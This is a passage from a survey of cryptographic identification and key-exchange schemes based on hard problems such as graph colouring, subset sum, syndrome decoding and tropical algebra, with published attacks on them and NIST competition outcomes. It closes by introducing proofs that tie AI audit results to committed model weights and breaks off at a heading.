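Grigoriev and Shpilrain also proposed an algebraic platform. A group is a set whose elements can be multiplied and inverted, and an endomorphism is a map from the group to itself that respects multiplication. Anna publishes two elements g and h, and her secret is an endomorphism that takes g to h. In each round she picks a reversible endomorphism ψ and sends ψ(h). She then reveals either ψ or her secret followed by ψ. For the free metabelian group of rank 2, Vitaly Roman'kov had shown how to translate any polynomial equation in whole numbers into a pair of elements, so that solutions of the equation correspond to endomorphisms.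 Finding the endomorphism is therefore NP-hard for some pairs.

### What an impersonator would have to know

Grigoriev and Shpilrain argued that nobody can reliably pass as Anna without her secret. In the colouring protocol, an impersonator sends Ben a graph and must be ready for either challenge. Challenge 0 requires a renaming that turns Anna's public graph into the one they sent, and challenge 1 requires a colouring of the one they sent. Anyone who has both can reverse the renaming and carry the colours over to Anna's public graph, which gives them her secret or another colouring that works just as well. Conversely, anyone who can colour the public graph can impersonate Anna. Impersonation is therefore equivalent to finding a colouring, apart from lucky guesses, which repeated rounds make unlikely.

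The argument resembles the Feige–Fiat–Shamir extractor but is less formal, since it refers to what the impersonator "should know" without defining a procedure that computes it. It is also narrower, because it considers only what the impersonator must know while trying to pass as Anna, whereas Feige and colleagues let the impersonator watch and question her first. The preprint repeats the argument for graph isomorphism and for endomorphisms, but not for subgraph isomorphism.

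In the preprint, Grigoriev and Shpilrain also cautioned that NP-hardness alone is not enough for security, because "the problem should be hard on 'most' randomly selected inputs". They considered graph colouring likely to meet this standard, citing a 1988 result by Ramarathnam Venkatesan and Leonid Levin, though they acknowledged that it concerned a "rather peculiar" variant in which the edges are coloured. For the free metabelian group, they knew only that hard pairs of elements exist, which doesn't show that Anna would pick one.

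The journal version, *Authentication schemes from actions on graphs, groups, or rings*, appeared in the *Annals of Pure and Applied Logic* in 2010. The term "zero-knowledge" no longer appears in the title or abstract, and the abstract no longer lists graph and subgraph isomorphism among the suitable hard problems. The journal version also adds a protocol based on graph homomorphisms, the first that Abdullah and Eftekhari attacked.

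### A graph that maps onto both public graphs

A homomorphism from one graph to another maps each vertex of the first to a vertex of the second so that adjacent vertices go to adjacent vertices. Unlike an isomorphism, it may map several vertices to the same one. A homomorphism to a triangle, for example, is a colouring with three colours, one for each corner. Deciding whether a homomorphism to a given target exists is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with solutions that can be checked quickly) unless the target is bipartite (colourable with two colours) or has a loop, an edge from a vertex to itself.

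In Abdullah and Eftekhari's restatement of the protocol, Anna publishes two graphs, Γ₁ and Γ₂, and keeps secret a homomorphism from Γ₁ onto Γ₂. In each round she constructs a new graph Γ with a homomorphism onto Γ₁ and sends Γ to Ben. If the challenge is 0, she reveals the map from Γ onto Γ₁. If it is 1, she composes that map with her secret one and reveals the resulting map from Γ onto Γ₂.

To pass, an impersonator needs a graph that maps onto both Γ₁ and Γ₂. According to Abdullah and Eftekhari, Grigoriev and Shpilrain had pointed this out themselves. This is a weakness because such a graph is easy to find using a standard construction called the tensor product. Its vertices are the pairs of one vertex from Γ₁ and one from Γ₂. Two pairs are adjacent when their first members are adjacent in Γ₁ and their second members are adjacent in Γ₂.

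Suppose Γ₁ is a 6-cycle, a ring of six vertices numbered 0 to 5 in order, and Γ₂ is a triangle with vertices a, b and c. Anna's secret might be the assignment of a, b, c, a, b, c to vertices 0 to 5. The product has 6 × 3 = 18 vertices. The vertex (0, a), for example, is adjacent to (1, b), (1, c), (5, b) and (5, c), because 0 is adjacent to 1 and 5 in the ring, and a is adjacent to b and c in the triangle. Every vertex has four neighbours, so there are 18 × 4 / 2 = 36 edges.

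The impersonator sends Ben this graph. If he asks for the map onto the 6-cycle, they tell him to drop the letter from each pair, so (0, a) goes to 0. If he asks for the map onto the triangle, they tell him to drop the number, so (0, a) goes to a. Both maps are homomorphisms because of how the product defines its edges, and both reach the whole of their targets. (Abdullah and Eftekhari swap the names of the two maps in one step of their description, but the attack itself is correct.)

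Anyone could find Anna's secret by hand in this small example, but the attack doesn't use the secret and works equally well on large graphs. If Γ₁ has 1,000 vertices and Γ₂ is still a triangle, finding the secret means colouring Γ₁ with three colours, which is NP-hard in the worst case. The product, however, has only 3,000 vertices, and a computer can build it almost immediately. Extra rounds don't help Ben, because the impersonator is certain to pass every one. Abdullah and Eftekhari seem right to call the protocol "completely impractical".

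The proof of equivalence for the colouring protocol doesn't apply to this protocol because it depends on reversing a map. A renaming can always be reversed, but the map from the product onto the 6-cycle can't, because it sends (0, a), (0, b) and (0, c) all to 0. Going back from 0 and then on to the triangle could therefore lead to any of the three corners. Getting a homomorphism would require choosing one pair for each vertex of the 6-cycle so that neighbours get adjacent pairs, and finding such a choice is the original hard problem. An impersonator can prepare both answers to the same commitment without knowing anything about the secret, whereas in Feige–Fiat–Shamir two such answers reveal it.

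The protocol doesn't even show that a secret exists. If we swap the two graphs, so that Γ₁ is the triangle and Γ₂ is the 6-cycle, there is no homomorphism from Γ₁ to Γ₂, because the triangle's three vertices are all adjacent to one another and the 6-cycle has no three such vertices. But the same 18-vertex product still maps onto both graphs, so someone could publish this pair as a public key and pass every test.

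The failure shows that a protocol can be insecure even if its underlying problem is hard. Finding a homomorphism between the public graphs may be as difficult as the designers hoped, but an impersonator doesn't need to find one. Ruling out such a shortcut requires a reduction showing that anyone who can impersonate the prover can also solve the underlying problem.

### Reading the colours off a renamed copy

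Ben carries out the attack on the colouring protocol. He waits for Anna to send a renamed copy of her public graph and chooses challenge 1, so she reveals a colouring of the copy. He then computes the renaming by solving the graph isomorphism problem, and uses it to carry the colours back to the original graph. He now has Anna's secret and can impersonate her to anyone. A bystander who overhears the conversation can do the same if challenge 1 comes up, and the chance that it never does in twenty honest rounds is about one in a million.

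Ben can do this because graph isomorphism is usually easy. Renaming doesn't change how many neighbours a vertex has. If only one vertex in Anna's graph has 507 neighbours, then only one vertex in the copy does too, and Ben has matched the first pair. After a few such matches, he can tell the other vertices apart by which matched vertices they are adjacent to. László Babai, Paul Erdős and Stanley Selkow proved in 1980 that a simple method, with running time proportional to the size of the input, works for almost all graphs. Abdullah and Eftekhari cite Brendan McKay's isomorphism program nauty, which handles random graphs with thousands of vertices. In 1997 Takunari Miyazaki constructed graphs on which nauty takes exponential time, but in 2009 Greg Tener published an algorithm that handles them in polynomial time.

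Abdullah and Eftekhari didn't try the attack on actual keys. The 1980 theorem covers graphs in which every possible edge is equally likely, whereas Anna's recipe leaves out all edges within a colour group. But she still decides every other edge by a coin flip, so there is little reason to expect her graphs to be any harder.

The attack doesn't disprove Grigoriev and Shpilrain's proposition that impersonation is equivalent to finding a colouring, although Abdullah and Eftekhari concluded that it did. Ben passes as Anna by first obtaining a colouring of her public graph, as the proposition says an impersonator must. The attack destroys the secrecy of the colouring. Before Anna has identified herself to anyone, an impersonator has to colour her graph from scratch. Afterwards, anyone who saw a round with challenge 1 only has to solve a graph isomorphism problem. The proposition is still true,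 but it no longer protects her because it doesn't cover what people can learn when she identifies herself.

The 2008 title promised zero-knowledge, but the standard test reveals a flaw in the protocol. Ben must be able to produce a typical conversation without Anna. For challenge 1, he would need a renamed copy of her graph and a colouring of that copy. He could easily colour a graph he made himself, but it would not be a copy of Anna's, and anyone who can solve graph isomorphism would notice. The protocol could therefore be zero-knowledge only if graph isomorphism were hard for Anna's graphs.

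### Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's envelopes

A colouring protocol without this leak had existed for more than twenty years when the preprint appeared. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson presented it at a conference in 1986 and published the full version in 1991 as *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*. The 2008 preprint doesn't cite it. The Sudoku game is a variant of the 1986 protocol.

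Anna has a graph and a colouring of it with three colours. In each round she shuffles the colours at random, commits to the new colour of every vertex and sends Ben the commitments. Ben picks an edge, Anna opens the commitments at its two ends, and Ben checks that the two colours differ. In the textbook *Cryptography*, each vertex's colour takes two commitments, so a graph with n vertices needs 2n commitments per round and Anna opens four.

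The vertices keep their public names throughout, so solving graph isomorphism doesn't help Ben. As in the Sudoku game, he could have written down what he sees without Anna's help. She also shuffles again before every round, so he can't combine what he learns from different rounds.

The drawback is the number of rounds. If Anna has no valid colouring, at least one edge must fail the check, but it may be the only bad edge among many. With 1,000 edges, a cheat survives a round with probability up to 999/1,000, and Ben needs about 13,800 rounds to bring the overall chance below one in a million. Grigoriev and Shpilrain's protocol needs only twenty rounds for that, whatever the size of the graph, because Anna reveals a complete colouring or a complete renaming each time, which also causes the leak.

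Goldreich and colleagues wanted a result that applied beyond graph colouring. Three-colouring is NP-complete, so any statement with a quickly checkable proof can be translated into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the statement is true. If secure encryption exists, every such statement therefore has a zero-knowledge proof. In principle, this includes the statement that a provider computed a given reply from committed weights, since somebody with the weights could check it by repeating the calculation, but the theorem doesn't make such a proof practical to compute.

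The same paper gives a zero-knowledge proof for graph isomorphism that needs no unproved assumption. The prover sends a copy of one of two isomorphic graphs with its vertices renamed, and the verifier asks for the renaming from one graph or the other to the copy. Grigoriev and Shpilrain's graph isomorphism scheme works the same way. The proof leaks nothing because, as Tselekounis (2012) observes in *Zero-knowledge Proofs*, the verifier could make random copies of either graph himself. As an identification scheme, it has the opposite weakness to the homomorphism protocol. An impersonator does need Anna's isomorphism, or another one between the same graphs, but can compute one from her public key in moments if the graphs are random.

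### Hard problems with easy instances

Grigoriev and Shpilrain knew that it is easy to tell that two random graphs are not isomorphic, since they usually differ in some obvious way. They pointed out that someone impersonating Anna faces a different problem, because he already knows the graphs in her key are isomorphic and has to find the isomorphism. But matching vertices by their neighbours, as in Ben's attack, solves that problem too.

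Anna might try to get around this by choosing special graphs. Designers of similar systems had already found that the choice matters. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2009) and the University of North Texas built a prototype of a graph isomorphism proof for airborne networks, and their experiments indicated that the graphs needed specific properties. The inventors of IzoSign, a graph-based signature scheme, first proposed random keys and later wrote a separate paper on choosing keys, *Proper Key Generation for the IzoSign Algorithm* by Szöllösi, Fehér and Marosits.

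Babai's 2015 algorithm for graph isomorphism limits how much such a choice can achieve. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means that for graphs with n vertices, the number of steps is at most about 2 raised to a fixed power of log n. This is more than polynomial but far less than exponential, and the bound holds for every pair of graphs, however carefully constructed. The algorithm isn't a practical attack, and it isn't needed for random graphs. But it means that no family of graphs can make Anna's secret exponentially hard to find as the graphs grow.

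In the worst case, colouring looks much safer by comparison, since it is NP-complete and no algorithm like Babai's is known for it. But Jonathan Turner's *Almost All k-Colorable Graphs Are Easy to Color* (1988) proved that, for any fixed number of colours k, a simple and fast algorithm colours almost all k-colourable graphs, meaning that the proportion it colours approaches 100% as the graphs grow. Twenty years later, Grigoriev and Shpilrain suggested that colouring was probably hard for most inputs.

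Anna's recipe shows why. Suppose she uses three colours and 3,000 vertices in equal groups. An impersonator first looks for a triangle, which is easy because the graph has millions of them. Its corners must have three different colours, which the impersonator can assign in any order. Any vertex adjacent to two of the corners must have the colour of the third. On average, this determines the colour of a quarter of the remaining vertices. Each of the others now has about 125 neighbours in each of the two colours it can't have, so only one colour is left for it. Two passes therefore colour the whole graph.

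The 2008 recipe doesn't specify how many colours Anna uses or how large the groups are, so Turner's theorem may not cover every key it could produce. But if she uses a few colours and groups of similar size, the impersonator can find her secret without talking to her. Abdullah and Eftekhari don't mention the theorem. Their attack requires a conversation with Anna and a graph isomorphism program, neither of which is needed against these keys.

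Better commitments do not help here. If Anna identified herself using the protocol of Goldreich and colleagues and a key made by this recipe, Ben would learn nothing from talking to her. An impersonator would still need a colouring of her graph, but could compute one.

### The 2012 repairs and later proposals

Abdullah and Eftekhari proposed a replacement for each protocol they had attacked. They also welcomed Grigoriev and Shpilrain's attempt to revive combinatorial cryptography, which had fallen out of favour after attackers broke knapsack encryption.

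The replacement for the homomorphism protocol uses subgraph isomorphism. Anna publishes a large graph and a small one, and her secret is the location of a copy of the small graph inside the large one. In each round she picks a region of the large graph that contains the secret copy, renames its vertices and sends the result to Ben. For challenge 0, she shows how the region fits into the large graph. For challenge 1, she shows where the small graph lies inside the region. An impersonator who can answer both challenges can locate the small graph in the region and the region in the large graph, which again gives them a working secret. The argument works here because fitting the region into the large graph never merges two vertices, so the map can be reversed.

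In the replacement for the colouring protocol, only a hidden part of the public graph is k-colourable. Anna again sends a renamed region containing the hidden part, then reveals either where the region belongs or a colouring of the hidden part. Abdullah and Eftekhari state that impersonation is equivalent to finding a part of the right size and a colouring of it.

Both propositions are about impersonation, and the paper doesn't prove that either protocol is zero-knowledge. In the new colouring protocol, Anna still shows Ben a complete colouring, which now stays secret only if he can't work out where the region belongs in the public graph. For this the paper relies on the NP-completeness of subgraph isomorphism, which is a worst-case result. Abdullah and Eftekhari had rejected graph isomorphism because a problem has to be hard on most random inputs, but they don't show that subgraph isomorphism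 meets that standard. They left open which kinds of graphs to use and how many vertices the graphs should have, and wrote that the complexity still needed detailed study.

Flores and Kahrobaei (2016), in *Cryptography with Right-Angled Artin Groups*, moved the homomorphism protocol from graphs to a family of groups built from graphs. Each vertex becomes a generator, one of the elements from which the group is built, and two generators commute (give the same product in either order) when an edge joins their vertices. Anna's secret is a homomorphism between two such groups that sends generators to generators. Flores and Kahrobaei left out graph isomorphism because of Babai's algorithm, but they don't cite the 2012 attack, which Eftekhari and Abdullah (2016) also published in a journal in November 2016. Flores and Kahrobaei argue that the protocol is secure because finding the secret is equivalent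 to the graph homomorphism problem and therefore NP-complete. They give no argument that an impersonator needs to find the secret, so moving the protocol to groups doesn't answer the attack.

Flores and Kahrobaei also proposed a scheme based on deciding whether two subgroups are isomorphic. For some groups in the family, no algorithm can solve this problem in general. Like NP-hardness, this is a worst-case result, even though it sounds stronger.

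In *Intractable Group-theoretic Problems Around Zero-knowledge Proofs* (2022), Betin Onur still lists the endomorphism version of Grigoriev and Shpilrain's framework as a zero-knowledge proof based on an NP-hard problem. The 2012 paper didn't attack this version. Betin Onur doesn't discuss in the entry whether the problem is hard for randomly generated keys.

*Eidolon* (2026) also returns to colouring, proposing a signature scheme based on k-colourability. It considers attacks by machine learning and concludes that combinatorial problems are again "a credible foundation for post-quantum signatures". One motive is the belief that quantum computers offer no shortcut for NP-complete problems. That belief is about the hardest instances, and Turner's algorithm runs on an ordinary computer, so a scheme like this depends on generating graphs that are hard for anyone else to colour even though their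 maker knows a colouring.

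## Knapsacks, permuted kernels and perceptrons under public attack

Long before the graph schemes, designers learned that a system based on a hard problem can still have keys that are easy to break. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key encryption systems. It relied on subset sum, also called the knapsack problem, an NP-complete problem that asks which numbers on a list add up to a given target. Adi Shamir broke the basic system in 1982, without finding a fast way to solve knapsacks in general. Between 1989 and 1995, cryptographers proposed three identification schemes that also use NP-complete problems but generate their keys differently. One of those problems now underlies a candidate for a US signature standard.

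### A knapsack with a hidden order

The recipient of an encrypted message must be able to solve every instance a sender creates, so Merkle and Hellman started from an easy list. In an easy list, each number is larger than the sum of all those before it, as in 2, 3, 6, 13. To find which of these add up to 21, Anna works down from the largest. She takes 13, which leaves 8, and then 6, which leaves 2. She skips 3 because it is too large, and 2 completes the sum.

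Anna disguises the list by multiplying each number by 17 modulo 31. The resulting list, 3, 20, 9, 4, is her public key. Ben encrypts the bits 1011 by adding the first, third and fourth numbers, and sends her the sum, 16. Anna multiplies 16 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17 because 11 × 17 = 187 leaves remainder 1 modulo 31. The result, 176, leaves remainder 21 modulo 31, and she reads off the bits from 21 as before.

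The public list looks random to anyone else, but Shamir realised that an attacker can use any multiplier and modulus that turn it into an easy list, not just Anna's own 11 and 31. Multiplying by 17 modulo 48, for example, turns 3, 20, 9, 4 into 3, 4, 9, 20, which is another easy list. It also turns Ben's 16 into 32 = 20 + 9 + 3, which gives the same bits. Any multiplier and modulus will work here if their ratio lies between 6/17 and 5/14. Shamir's algorithm finds such a range in polynomial time for almost all keys. Merkle had offered $1,000 to anyone who could break a stronger version that repeats the disguise several times, and Ernest Brickell won the money in 1984.

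Subset sum is still NP-complete. The attacks work because Anna's recipe leaves a pattern in the keys, and she needs some such pattern to decrypt. Identification is less demanding because Anna only has to know one solution to one instance. She can choose a solution at random and build an otherwise random instance around it, as all three of the later schemes do. She then doesn't need to disguise an easy problem, although an instance built around a solution can still be easy, as the graph-colouring keys showed.

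### Shamir's permuted kernels

Shamir, who had helped invent the Feige–Fiat–Shamir scheme, wanted something that a cheaper smart card could compute. His 1989 scheme uses numbers of eight bits instead of hundreds. Anna publishes a matrix A and a list of numbers v, and her secret is a reordering π of the list such that

A · v_π = 0 (mod p).

Suppose A is the single row (1, 2, 3), the list is (1, 3, 4), and p = 7. Of the list's six possible orders, only (3, 4, 1) works. It gives 1×3 + 2×4 + 3×1 = 14, which is a multiple of 7.

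To identify herself, Anna hides the reordered list by adding random numbers to it. The matrix turns the reordered list into zeros, so it gives the same result for the masked list as for the random numbers alone, and Ben can check this without learning the order. He can instead ask a question that checks whether she used the published numbers. Before asking either question, he picks a random multiplier for the reordered list, which leaves a cheat with a (p + 1)/2p chance of passing each round. With Shamir's p = 251, that is just over one half, so twenty rounds reduce it to about one in a million.

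Shamir suggested matrices of 16 × 32 and 37 × 64. In 1992 Jean Georgiades and a French group independently published faster attacks, which Jacques Patarin and Pascal Chauvaud improved a year later. The French group's attack works on two parts of the permutation separately, storing partial results for one part in a large table and looking for matches with the other. The scheme survived these attacks. Pointcheval and Poupard (2003), in *A New NP-Complete Problem and Public-Key Identification*, took them into account when comparing it with other schemes and used a 16 × 34 matrix, two columns wider than Shamir's smaller one.

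### Stern's random codes

Jacques Stern's 1993 scheme uses a problem from the theory of error-correcting codes, which engineers use to repair messages that arrive with some bits flipped. Anna publishes a matrix H of zeros and ones and a short string s, known as a syndrome. Her secret is a string e such that

H · e = s (mod 2), where e contains exactly w ones.

In other words, she knows w columns of H that add up to s. If the columns are 110, 011, 111 and 100, with s = 001 and w = 2, the only answer is the first and third columns. Finding e is equivalent to decoding a random linear code, which Elwyn Berlekamp, Robert McEliece and Henk van Tilborg proved NP-complete in 1978.

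*A Survey on Code-based Cryptography* (Weger, Gassner and Rosenthal, 2022) describes how McEliece used codes for encryption in 1978. He took a code whose structure makes decoding easy and disguised it as a random one, much as Merkle and Hellman disguised their lists. Stern did not need to disguise a code, so the H in his scheme is random.

In each round Ben asks one of three questions. Together, the three questions let him check that Anna's random mask is genuine, that her string gives the right syndrome, and that it has the right number of ones. A cheater can prepare for two of the three questions and so passes a round with probability 2/3. Ben therefore needs 35 rounds to bring a cheater's chance of passing them all below one in a million.

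Stern's original matrix was 256 × 512, with w = 56. The basic attack, which Eugene Prange published in 1962, is to guess a random half of the columns. If all 56 of Anna's columns are among them, linear algebra finds e, but the chance of this is only about 1 in 2⁶¹ per guess. Later algorithms allow a few of Anna's columns to fall outside the chosen half, which makes a lucky guess more likely. Pointcheval (1995), in *A New Identification Scheme Based on the Perceptrons Problem*, put the best known attack at about 2⁶⁸ operations, and Pointcheval and Poupard still used the same matrix size eight years later.

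That size would be far too small now, mainly because cryptographers demand a larger security margin. Designers in the 1990s considered 2⁶⁴ operations out of reach. The US standards institute NIST now sets its minimum at the work needed to break the AES-128 cipher, which it estimates at 2¹⁴³ basic logic operations.

### Perceptrons and simulated annealing

Pointcheval took his own problem from machine learning. A perceptron is a simple artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum. In the perceptrons problem, every entry of the matrix A is +1 or −1, and the task is to find a vector y, also made of +1s and −1s, for which no row of A · y is negative. Many vectors usually qualify. The permuted version therefore also publishes the values of the rows in no particular order, as a collection S, and asks for a y with

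{(A · y)₁, …, (A · y)ₘ} = S.

Suppose the matrix has the rows (+ + + + +), (+ + + − −) and (+ + − + −). Seven of the 32 possible vectors give no row a negative value, but only (+ + + + −) gives the values 3, 3, 3. Anna publishes the matrix and these values and keeps the vector secret. To make a key, she chooses the vector and the matrix at random, then reverses the signs of any row whose value is negative.

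Ben has four possible questions, and a cheat can prepare for three of them, so a cheat passes each round with probability 3/4. It takes 48 rounds to reduce the chance of passing them all to one in a million. A version with five messages per round instead of three lowers the cheat's chance of passing a round to about 2/3.

Pointcheval recommended a 101 × 117 matrix after trying several attacks. The best was simulated annealing, which starts with a random vector and flips one entry at a time. It keeps flips that bring the negative rows closer to zero and sometimes accepts a bad flip to avoid getting stuck, but less often as it goes on. This solved the unpermuted problem in 85 seconds. But a matrix of this size has about 4.7 billion such solutions, and annealing could not favour the one that matched S. Pointcheval estimated the total work at 2⁶⁴ operations, or roughly 13,000 years on his computer,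 and ended the paper by inviting readers to attack the scheme.

Lars Knudsen and Willi Meier did so in 1999. They gave the annealing a better score to minimise, and according to Pointcheval and Poupard this solved the unpermuted problem 280 times faster than the 1995 estimate. Applied to the whole attack, that speedup reduces 2⁶⁴ to about 2⁵⁶, the number of keys in the DES cipher. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. Pointcheval and Poupard raised the minimum size to 121 × 137 and suggested 201 × 217 for "very secure applications".

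The 2003 paper addresses average-case hardness by choosing dimensions that give a typical key about one solution, and it recommends leaving out unusual keys that are probably weaker. The new minimum of 121 × 137 was still probably too low when the paper appeared. It was already one of the sizes in the 1995 paper, and at EUROCRYPT 2002 John Clark and Jeremy Jacob had reported that all the recommended sizes were unsafe. They ran the annealing many times with deliberately distorted scores and recorded which entries settled earliest, since those were usually correct. Pointcheval and Poupard don't cite this work.

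None of these attacks affected the protocol itself. Pointcheval had proved that anyone who can answer all four questions either knows a solution or has found two inputs with the same hash, and his proof still holds. In this respect his scheme was much better than the graph homomorphism protocol, which an impersonator could pass without a solution.

Pointcheval and Poupard compared the three schemes at what they considered roughly equal security. The round counts below are for a cheating probability of one in a million. Where there are two figures, the second is for the five-message version.

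| Scheme | Matrix | Cheat's chance per round | Rounds | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted kernels | 16 × 34, modulo 251 | 2/3 or 1/2 | 35 or 20 | 2.2 or 1.6 KB |
| Syndrome decoding | 256 × 512, modulo 2 | 2/3 | 35 | 3.6 KB |
| Permuted perceptrons | 121 × 137, entries ±1 | 3/4 or 2/3 | 48 or 35 | 6.3 or 6.4 KB |

### Which problems reached NIST's competition

The Fiat–Shamir transform turns identification schemes like these into signature schemes, which is how most of them are used today. In 2022 NIST asked for more signature schemes that quantum computers can't break, because two of the three it had already chosen relied on structured lattices and it wanted alternatives in case those failed. It received 50 submissions and accepted 40, of which 14 were left in October 2024 (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature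 Schemes*, 2024). In May 2026 NIST cut the list to nine (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2026). It has not yet chosen a winner, and this round should last about two years, according to The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026).

Stern's problem is still the basis of a candidate, SDitH (Syndrome Decoding in the Head), which replaces his three questions with a more efficient method. The prover splits the secret into shares, simulates several parties who check it together, and reveals some of the parties' records, but never enough to reconstruct the secret.

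SDitH needed a correction almost at once. Carrier (2023), in *Round 1 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, pointed out that each key had between 31 and 748 solutions, depending on the parameters. An attacker needs to find only one, so the scheme was about 1 to 9 bits less secure than claimed. The designers changed the parameters so that the expected number of solutions is below 1.1. Pointcheval had counted the solutions of his keys for the same reason in 1995.

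PERK, a candidate based on Shamir's problem, reached the second round. In 2024 NIST noted that the problem was about 30 years old but its exact difficulty was still uncertain, and asked for more research. Budroni, Defranceschi and Pintore (2025) responded in *Recursion Enabled* with improved algorithms for attacking it. Neither PERK nor CROSS, which uses a newer variant of Stern's problem, is among the nine. Their elimination doesn't imply that anyone broke them, since NIST also considers speed and size. None of the 40 accepted candidates used permuted perceptrons.

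### How often submissions fail

NIST's earlier competition for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures offers evidence of how often new schemes fail, which individual cases can't show. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, reviewed all 69 submissions that NIST posted in 2017. Attackers had broken 21 by the end of the first round and another 12 by the time he wrote, for a total of 33, or 48%.

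"Broken" here means that the smallest proposed version is easier to break than AES-128, so the count includes both near misses and total failures. EMBLEM missed the target by an estimated 7 bits. WalnutDSA, a signature scheme built on braid groups, allowed forgeries in under a second. Bernstein counted unclear cases as unbroken and warns that the true failure rate could be much higher.

Of the 48 submissions still unbroken after the first round, NIST kept 28 and dropped 20. According to Bernstein's lists, attackers later broke ten of the 28 but only two of the 20. NIST may have chosen badly, but a more likely explanation is that researchers had more reason to attack schemes that might become standards. If so, some of the dropped schemes are unbroken only because nobody has tried very hard to break them.

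The best-known failure is SIKE, an encryption scheme that survived five years of the competition. NIST advanced it to the fourth round a few weeks before two teams published fast attacks in 2022, and a follow-up attack on one of its larger versions took 11 seconds. SIKE's secret was an isogeny, a map between two elliptic curves, and users also had to publish where the map sends certain points. The attacks need those extra points, so, as with the knapsack, they broke the keys without solving the general problem. SQIsign, a signature scheme that uses isogenies without publishing such points, is one of the nine candidates still in NIST's newer competition.

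These are mostly encryption schemes, which often need hidden structure, so 48% may be too pessimistic for identification schemes. But the submitters knew that cryptographers worldwide would examine their work, and a scheme published in an ordinary journal may never get that attention. China's new competition has started similarly. *NGCC Round 1* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that researchers broke five of its designs outright on the second day of public review in September 2026.

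### Tropical and other semirings

Bernstein also mentions the "terrible track record" of encryption systems that advertise non-commutative algebra, in which a × b and b × a can differ, as a security improvement. Such proposals continue to appear. Many are for key exchange, in which two people agree on a shared secret over a public channel, and one group of these uses tropical algebra.

In tropical algebra, "adding" two numbers means taking the smaller one (or, in another version, the larger), and "multiplying" them means ordinary addition. For example, 3 ⊕ 5 = 3 and 3 ⊗ 5 = 8. This is a semiring, a system with addition and multiplication but not necessarily subtraction. Grigoriev and Shpilrain, who had proposed the graph-based schemes, introduced tropical algebra to cryptography in 2013. Computers can do the operations very quickly, and the lack of subtraction rules out the usual linear algebra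 attacks. Solving systems of tropical polynomial equations is also NP-hard in general.

Anna and Ben agree on a public matrix W and two families of matrices, where any two matrices in the same family commute. Anna picks a secret matrix from each family, p₁ and q₁, and sends u = p₁Wq₁. Ben does the same and sends v = p₂Wq₂. Both can then compute the shared key, p₁p₂Wq₂q₁.

As with the knapsack, the eavesdropper doesn't have to recover what Anna chose, in this case p₁ and q₁. Each is a combination of known matrices with unknown coefficients, so multiplying them out produces products of unknowns, xᵢyⱼ, which make the equations hard to solve. *Marginal Sets in Semigroups and Semirings* (Buchinskiy, Kotov and colleagues, 2025) explains how to avoid these products. The eavesdropper replaces each one with a single unknown zᵢⱼ, which makes the equations linear, and finds any values that reproduce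 u. Using the same values with v in place of W gives the shared key, even if no pair p₁ and q₁ corresponds to them.

Matvei Kotov and Alexander Ushakov had broken the original tropical scheme by 2018. Grigoriev and Shpilrain proposed a different construction in 2019, and several teams showed it was also insecure. Others tried special kinds of matrices, and attacks on those followed.

Otero Sánchez and López Ramos (2024), in *Cryptanalysis of a Key Exchange Protocol Based on a Congruence-Simple Semiring Action*, broke a related 2007 proposal that was not limited to tropical algebra. Its designers, Gérard Maze, Chris Monico and Joachim Rosenthal, had recommended congruence-simple semirings because they can't be collapsed into smaller ones, which an attacker could use to learn something about the secret. But when such a semiring isn't an ordinary ring, adding an element to itself changes nothing,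 and the attack uses this property.

For example, in the version of tropical algebra where adding two numbers gives the larger one, suppose Anna's message is 7 and she made it by adding a secret selection from the public values 2, 4, 7 and 9. The attacker adds each public value to 7 and keeps the ones that leave it unchanged, which are 2, 4 and 7. Their sum is 7, whichever of them Anna used. The real attack does the same with matrices, then applies the resulting combination to Ben's message to get the shared key. The attacker has to assume a limit m on the degree of Anna's secret polynomials. For n × n matrices, the work then grows only as m²n³.

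In November 2024 J. Jackson and R. Perumal published a key exchange for industrial devices that replaces each tropical number with a triple of them. Otero Sanchez (2025), in *Cryptoanalysis of a tropical triad matrix semiring key exchange protocol*, showed that a triple (a, b, c) behaves exactly like the 3 × 3 tropical matrix with rows (a, b, c), (c, a, b) and (b, c, a). The new scheme was therefore an ordinary tropical scheme with matrices three times as wide. An algorithm that Sulaiman Alhussaini, Craig Collett and Sergei Sergeev had published earlier in 2024 solved the underlying problem with a success rate near 100%.

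Buchinskiy and colleagues have proposed another repair. They insert extra matrices that stop the eavesdropper from rearranging the product and substituting v for W. This blocks a known attack, but several earlier repairs also blocked known attacks.

### Why some of these problems lasted

A newly proposed problem can survive public attack. The multivariate scheme UOV is about 25 years old and is still a candidate at NIST, although an attack in the early 2020s slightly reduced the security of some of its parameter sets. The problem of decoding random codes has held up even longer. If cryptographers had rejected every unfamiliar problem, they would have few alternatives to lattices today.

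Subset sum, permuted kernels, syndrome decoding and permuted perceptrons are all NP-complete, so NP-completeness doesn't explain which problems lasted. Shamir broke knapsack keys within four years, and the recommended perceptron sizes lasted seven. Syndrome decoding, the problem Stern used, held up much better. Its keys are random instances of a problem that coding theorists already wanted to solve for other reasons, and decades of work on it produced gradual improvements that designers could offset with larger keys.

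A problem can be old without having had that kind of study. NIST called the difficulty of the permuted kernel problem uncertain 35 years after it was introduced, because relatively few people had worked on it until a signature scheme gave them a reason to.

A good record also doesn't automatically extend to variants. SNOVA, another of the nine candidates, adds algebraic structure to UOV to shrink its large public keys. Researchers attacked some of its parameters during the first round, the designers changed them, and a second attack followed. NIST kept SNOVA because some of the original parameters survived both attacks, but it has more doubts about SNOVA's security than about that of the other compact versions of UOV. The same concern applies to proofs about AI models that rely on recently designed hash functions.

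## Certificates that tie an audit result to hidden weights

To support the claim that the auditor ran the audit on particular weights, a proof has to connect those hidden weights to a test result. Since 2024 several research groups have built systems for such proofs. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a test result, and a proof that the committed weights gave that result. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

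### A benchmark score with a proof attached

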